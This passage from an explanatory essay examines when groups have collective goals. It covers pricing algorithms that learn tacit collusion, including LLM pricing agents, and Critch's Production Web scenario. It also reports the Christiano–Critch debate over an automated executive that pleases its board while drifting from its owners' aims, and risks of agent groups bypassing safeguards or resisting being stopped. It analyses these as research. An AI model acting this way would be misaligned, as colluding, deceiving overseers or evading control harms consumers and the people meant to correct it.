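Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their approach on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. If a country pollutes by q and the world by Q, a citizen's utility is

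aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers then lowered citizens' taste for pollution, *a*, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

The high-level model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 of these changes to translate citizens' new preferences into new preferences for their countries, then tested it on another 500. For comparison, they recorded the error from assuming that pollution would stay the same after each change.

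| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error assuming no change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Success was guaranteed here because adding up the citizens' utilities means adding up their values of a, b and d, so the total has the form that the high-level model assumes. The researchers acknowledge that the summary is exact here, and the small remaining error arises because the network had to learn the translation from examples.

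Median voting, which adopts the middle one of the citizens' preferred levels, is the more interesting success because no such algebra guarantees it.

The failure of the random dictator rule is harder to interpret. The rule draws one citizen from each country and follows that person's wishes. After the draw, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences. The network had no information about who would be drawn, so it couldn't have predicted individual results accurately. The negative figure suggests that such a country has no single goal across draws, though it could still have a clear goal after each one.

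The table also uses a weak baseline, which predicts the effect of a change by assuming that nothing changes. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well, but the paper reports no such comparison. It presents the simulation as a proof of concept.

More importantly, every change in the simulation altered what citizens themselves wanted, as the toll altered each driver's costs, and none resembled the fine on the city. So we can't tell from the results whether the countries have collective goals or the model is a good summary of an equilibrium among their citizens. The framework generally describes equilibria, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that it doesn't naturally cover how agents reach them or cases where learning agents cycle without settling.

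We can work out what a fine would do, however. Suppose a country has to pay F dollars per unit of pollution and divides the bill equally among its citizens, whose utility is measured in dollars. Under VCG, the country maximises total utility, which includes every citizen's share of the fine, so it cuts its pollution exactly as a single agent facing the whole fine would. Even if the citizens are as selfish as Pigou's drivers, the procedure counts the whole cost because the vote sets one level for everyone, whereas each driver chooses only one car's route. This predicted response, based on how the country decides, is better evidence than the 95% that the country can pursue something as a group.

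### Is a good prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would object to the contrast between having a goal and merely being well described as having one. He thinks we are justified in taking the *intentional stance* towards something, or treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, when this helps us predict what it will do.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system pursues it fairly well. In the general version of the method, simpler explanations start with more weight. If the two kinds start out equally likely, and the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.008 under the agent explanations and 0.002 under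 the device explanations, the probability that the system is an agent is 80%.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the contrast with three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the physical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network with a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is a very short description of what the network does.

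The method depends heavily on which behaviour the observer has seen. Kenton and colleagues object that it considers only what a system actually does, so an observer using it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The same could happen with the tolled traffic. The description "these drivers want to keep total travel time down" is short, and it predicts how they respond to every change in the highway's speed. But it fails to predict their response to the fine, whereas "each driver wants to save time and money" predicts both responses. A defender of the predictive view can therefore agree that the drivers have no collective goal, as long as the view counts both past successes and predictions about untried changes.

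MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is to its left or right and go towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. The best prediction based on wanting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for the goal of bringing it about.

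Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. Untolled traffic on Pigou's roads could likewise score highly on the goal of a short average trip, because an hour is the *longest* average the two roads allow. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such cases a negative score would fix this.

They also acknowledge a more serious limitation. The measure covers only the conditions in which someone observed the system, and a false goal can predict behaviour well in those conditions because it happens to correlate with the true one. They suggest that experiments changing the system's circumstances might distinguish the two. This version of the predictive view is close to Kenton and colleagues' criterion and is probably the most defensible one.

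### Who draws the boundary?

Some researchers think that even a perfect experiment would leave the question of whether a system has a goal partly up to the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts in pursuit of it. They argue that applying each of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

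The methods above do depend on such choices. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller labels some variables as *mechanisms* (the rules that govern the others). MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives any predictable system the top score for the goal of doing whatever it does, unless the observer leaves the system's actions out of the list of possible goals.

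*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that scores of this kind show only how well a model fits a system. It also describes a problem that is especially serious for groups. If two mice are racing for the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. The paper accepts that such measures can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

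Abel and colleagues are right that somebody has to choose a boundary and a list of variables, but they go too far if they mean that this makes the result arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. Pigou's roads show why the result need not be arbitrary. Suppose the city council responds to the fine by introducing the toll. If one observer counts the council as part of the group, the group responds to the fine and half the cars move to the highway. If another counts only the drivers and holds the council's policy fixed, almost no cars move. Both observers can agree on how many cars would move in each case, and the difference between the two numbers shows that the council, not the drivers, is responding to the fine.

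## AI agents: high prices without agreement and harm without a shared goal

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two pricing programs in a simulated market would learn to keep prices high without being told to. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling items on Amazon had already automated their pricing.

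Each program sets prices for one of two firms, whose products are similar and each cost 1 to make. The cheaper product sells more but doesn't take every customer. In *Artificial Collusion*, a critical re-examination of the experiment, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate that firms considering only the current round would both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A company that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each.

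### A table of estimates

The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every possible pair of prices from the previous round and a column for every price it can charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the program's own future profit if it charges that price after that pair, with each round's profit counting 5% less than the previous round's.

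After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

Suppose the old estimate was 5, the round brought a profit of 0.30, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

At first the programs pick prices at random, which fills in their tables. In the main experiment they still pick at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million. Neither table contains anything about the rival's profit, and the programs can communicate only through their prices.

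The researchers measured the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn what they would under a single owner. It averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. It stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much the programs experimented. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

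The researchers then took control of one program for a single round and made it undercut the other. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, regardless of how far it had been undercut. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the firm that made them. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 situations, the largest possible basin of attraction.

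### Punishment or a by-product of learning

Many economists count high prices as *collusion* only if some arrangement rewards firms for keeping them high and punishes them for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues think their programs learned such an arrangement. Their evidence is that after a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again. They say this would be hard to explain if the programs were just a stable system returning mechanically to rest.

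That argument is weak. A ball flicked from the bottom of a bowl also moves further away before it rolls back. Once learning has stopped, two fixed tables are a stable system that returns mechanically to rest, whether or not we call what they do punishment. In one session that the researchers mapped in full, prices also fell before they rose again from every starting point except the usual one. In some of those starting points a firm had charged more than usual, which a cartel has little reason to punish.

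den Boer and colleagues show that a price war followed by a recovery can come from rules that leave one firm free to undercut. They allow only a high and a low price. Multiplying their profits by 100, each firm earns 33.8 if both prices are high and 22.3 if both are low. A firm that undercuts alone earns 36.8, and its rival gets 11.8. Now suppose firms A and B follow these rules:

| Last round | A's next price | B's next price |
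|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an experimenter forces A to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next round and the high price after that. A earns about 59 over the two rounds instead of 68, so B appears to have punished the cut. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could do so in every round and earn 36.8 each time. B forgoes this extra profit even though no threat of punishment deters it.

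This is a good reason not to infer a threat from the price pattern alone, but Calvano and colleagues also checked whether their programs could have earned more. B is giving up about 8% of what it could earn, whereas their programs gave up 0.2% on average. In about half of their sessions, neither program could have earned more against the other's final rules. If undercutting would bring in more today but not more overall, the rival's later response must cancel the gain. So at least in those sessions, the high prices seem to depend on a deterrent. The high prices also nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which a program needs in order to respond to undercutting.

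Still, high prices don't always require punishment. When den Boer and colleagues ran the two-price version, only about 43% of runs ended in an equilibrium with rules that punish undercutting, but both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. They also object to measuring collusion by profit gain, since two firms that always charged the monopoly price, whatever the other did, would score 100% without any punishment.

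Two pricing programs could get stuck at a high price by accident. Suppose they have no memory of past prices and each keeps one estimate of what each price earns. Both last tried the low price when the other was also charging it, so they estimate that it earns 22.3. Both now charge the high price, which earns each of them 33.8. Neither tries the low price again, so their estimates for it stay at 22.3, even though a program that switched to it alone would now earn 36.8.

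Forcing one agent to undercut for a single round wouldn't end the high prices. With the update weights used above (and no allowance for the future), the undercutter's estimate for the low price would rise only to 24.5, and its rival's estimate for the high price would fall only to 30.5, so both would go straight back to the high price. The high price would persist even though neither agent threatens the other or remembers who undercut whom.

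A program that also calculated what it would have earned at other prices would avoid this trap. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares these two ways of learning in programs that give no weight to future profits and therefore can't be responding to threats. Programs that also calculate profits at prices they didn't charge end up pricing competitively, while those that learn only from the prices they did charge can end up well above that level. According to den Boer and colleagues, the economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise suggested in 2020 that "seemingly collusive" prices come partly from too little experimentation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other programs that reach high prices when they can't explore much, even though they keep too little information about the past to make a threat.

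Each explanation is probably right about some programs. But even real punishment wouldn't show that the two firms have a collective goal. A firm can keep its price high just to protect its own profit, since undercutting would start a price war that costs it money.

### Newer programs and real markets

Learning takes so long in these experiments that it is hard to say what they imply for real firms. den Boer and colleagues calculate that if each round's profit counts 5% less than the last, the rounds after round 165 contribute less than 0.1% of the total the firms are meant to maximize. The programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and they choose prices almost entirely at random in the first 165. Random pricing earns more than competitive pricing in this market only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the available prices were spread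 evenly around the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competitive pricing.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares the million or so rounds with real prices that change about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years. It finds that more advanced algorithms can learn much faster and, in some runs, reach high prices at which each algorithm is responding as well as it can to the other. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), programs that use neural networks in place of a table also reached high prices without being told to. These results matter because, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out, there is no evidence that real firms use Q-learning widely.

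In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used large language models to set prices. Their pricing agents quickly reached high prices, partly because of concerns about starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies competing firms that use different language models, in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used.

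*Who Leads and Who Collects* also reviews evidence from real markets. In local German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the programs adapting to each other. Other research finds that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of them charge more.

### Do the two programs share a goal?

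The experiment by Calvano and colleagues is detailed enough to test against the criteria for a collective goal. During training, each program had already encountered random price cuts of every size, and random experiments alone had updated each cell about 20 times on average. The forced price cut that the programs appear to overcome together was therefore not a new obstacle. A better test would change the market after training. Den Boer and colleagues mention a study in which collusion broke down when researchers took trained programs out of their training environment.

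The programs represent more than a thermostat does. Given what happened in the last round, each program's table predicts the program's own profit from charging each of the 15 prices. If both firms charged 1.78 last time, that price has the highest predicted profit in both tables, but it isn't stored anywhere as a target.

Each program's pursuit of its own profit, together with the way it learns, also seems enough to explain the pattern. When the researchers made the programs value a profit one round later at only 35% of an immediate one, the profit gain fell to 16%. A gain of about 12% would arise just from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. We can predict this drop without assuming a collective goal, though the result doesn't rule one out, since a joint project can also collapse when its members stop caring about the future.

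The clearest evidence that the pair doesn't act as a single profit-seeker comes from markets where the firms' costs differ. A single owner would shift sales to the firm with lower costs. Calvano and colleagues trained programs in such markets and found that the gains from high prices went disproportionately to the *less* efficient firm, which lowered the total gain. A human cartel might make the same compromise if its members couldn't pay each other, but then its goal wouldn't be the highest total profit either.

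The third and fourth criteria are easier to test with language models, because a researcher can ask for the reasoning behind a price and then change the instructions. Once an agent learns that its rival can't retaliate, it should undercut the rival if it was keeping its price high to protect its own firm from a price war, but not if it was pursuing the two firms' joint profit.

### Walkers and the Production Web

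Some AI researchers worry that many systems, each doing something reasonable, could cause much greater harm in a similar way. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) introduced the term RAAP for a process that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is *robust*. It is *agent-agnostic* because different people can lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains in a comment as tkgilbert that roles and market structure account for such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

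Critch's main example is a fictional economy he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that hold back lose business. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, until they no longer need human workers or outside suppliers. Regulators can't keep up, and it is hard to make a legal case against companies that supply the public with cheap goods. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't.

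Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending is the same because competitive pressure rewards the companies that produce faster. He describes this pressure as a *control loop* that keeps the world moving towards faster production, and suggests looking for such loops because they help predict the outcome without predicting who will do what.

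Competitive pressure is closer to Nozick's filter, which removes whatever doesn't fit, than to a heating controller. The controller is also a control loop, but it has a target temperature. Under competitive pressure, a company's success depends on how it compares with its rivals, and the pressure would not stop at any level of production.

Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks the label would confuse more than it helps. For readers who still want to use it, he sketches a definition under which such a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across those of its members and it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one member. The crate market would easily qualify. It includes each trader's bids but not the rest of the trader's life, and the price would still settle near 20 dollars if one of many traders went home. So Critch is right to avoid the word,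 at least if "agent" is supposed to imply a goal.

His two examples also differ in a way the term doesn't capture. The walkers want to have dinner together, so if they hear that the restaurant has closed, they will stop and choose another. In the Production Web, even if everyone knew where the economy was heading, each company would still lose business by slowing down alone.

In a shorter story by Critch, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and retaliate with everything they have. Each country wants to deter the other, but one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Having people retaliate under the same orders doesn't prevent the war. Threats that usually keep the peace produce an outcome neither country wanted, much as threats between pricing programs can keep a price high when neither program was targeting that price.

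### What if every company served its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, questioned the Production Web in the discussion afterwards. He asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. Competition may force companies to produce efficiently, he argued, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. A company that served its owners would spend the proceeds on what the owners wanted, and would try hard to secure food and oxygen if these were running out. An automated chief executive would also warn the board. Christiano concluded that the story works only if the individual systems are badly misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their owners want.

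Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the board at first holds regular meetings to correct the automated chief executive's decisions. It then drops the meetings because they slow the company down, despite a warning that the decisions will get worse. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, which Critch blames partly on antitrust law.

A small example shows what each of them gets right. Suppose two companies share a market worth 20. If only one drops its meetings, it wins 14 of the 20, but mistakes made without supervision cost its owners 3.

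| | B keeps meetings | B drops meetings |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps meetings | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 11 |
| A drops meetings | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Each board does better by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 instead of 10, though nobody has 7 as a goal. A binding agreement to keep the meetings would solve the problem, as Critch says. So would a chief executive that made no costly mistakes when unsupervised, because both companies would then get 10 without meetings. This supports Christiano's claim that better alignment would remove the harm.

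The example also depends on how much business a company wins by dropping its meetings. If it won 11 of the 20 instead of 14, it would be left with 8 after paying for its mistakes, and both boards would keep their meetings. Christiano thinks the real advantage of neglecting human interests is small. He imagines that one person reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, that person's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano roughly estimated that it would fall by half. Critch worries more about small advantages that add up before anyone notices and that others then copy.

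Christiano was also unwilling to call the chief executive in Critch's reply only slightly misaligned. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. Another participant doubted that competition between companies could go so far, since a handful of governments could force a slowdown and would have strong reasons to do so. A reader who otherwise praised the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, so the pressure to automate may be weaker than it is in the story.

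Christiano and Critch agree that the web could produce an outcome nobody wants. They disagree about how large the pressure is and which remedy is more promising, not about whether the web has a goal.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, which they called *gradual disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, it removes part of what sustains this equilibrium, and institutions could stop responding to human needs even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less reason to keep voters content.

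A wider survey of multi-agent risks, published the same year by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes failures to coordinate, conflict and unwanted cooperation. It also considers whether a group of AI systems could become an agent in its own right. Jørgensen and colleagues cite it for the worry that several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. They also mention two dangers that call for different responses. Competing AI agents may exhaust a shared resource, which requires no collective goal. A group of agents may also combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the group would look for another way in if the first were blocked.

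### What each mistake costs

The crate market shows how either mistake can make a policy fail. A crate cost 20 dollars until disease led sellers to offer 15 fewer crates at every price, which raised the price to 23 dollars. Suppose the government blames a conspiracy. It finds no agreement, but fines some innocent sellers so heavily that a tenth of the supply disappears. The price then rises to about 24.15 dollars. Negotiating with "the market" would not help either, because no trader can promise a lower price on everyone's behalf.

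Now suppose the sellers did conspire to withhold 15 crates. The price is again 23, but this time the government blames disease and pays new farmers to supply 15 more crates at every price. This would return the price to 20 if disease were the cause, but the conspirators can withhold another 15 crates and keep it at 23. If the supply curve reflects their costs, they would earn about 80 dollars more per round by doing this than by letting the price fall. The government would then have paid for 15 extra crates without any benefit to consumers.

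Looking for a culprit causes similar trouble with pricing programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that US law generally allows firms to keep prices high without communicating, and that the algorithmic pricing cases brought so far involved an agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. Investigators could look for messages between those sellers, but there are none to find when two programs become stuck at a high price on their own. The paper warns that a test for punishment could miss such programs too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* raises the related question of who should be liable when no person intended to collude.

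Adding a competitor makes more sense if the high price is an equilibrium. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain was lower with a third firm. A cartel, however, might invite the newcomer to join. A policy that only changed incentives would also have been poorly suited to the alleged egg-price scheme. If the producers were manipulating the published quotation, paying farmers to keep more hens would have given the producers a reason to place more bids.

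With the Production Web, the equivalent of searching for a culprit would be shutting down the most aggressive company. Its rivals would take its customers and face the same pressure as before. Critch recommends reducing that pressure and also giving individual systems stronger preferences against harming people, and considers both arguably necessary. Gilbert thinks the market failures involved might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. But if a group of AI systems were really pursuing production as a collective goal, it would try to get around a tax on production or a limit on computing power.

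Changing incentives is more informative than looking for a culprit, because an investigation that finds no agreement may just have missed it. In the crate market, the extra supply brings the price down to 20 if there was a disease, whereas a price that stays at 23 because the established sellers have withheld more crates points to a conspiracy. This favours trying the incentives first when the harm is small and reversible, as with a few months of expensive crates. It is much riskier with a capable group of AI agents, which could use those months to make itself harder to stop.

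A regulator doesn't always have to decide whether firms are acting together. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that some researchers argue high prices harm consumers whatever rule or learning method produced them. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a proposal for a statistical audit that regulators could run on data that pricing programs already collect. Such an audit can detect a program that prices too high without establishing whether it is acting together with another. It can't show what the firms will do after the audit begins, which still depends on whether they are acting together.
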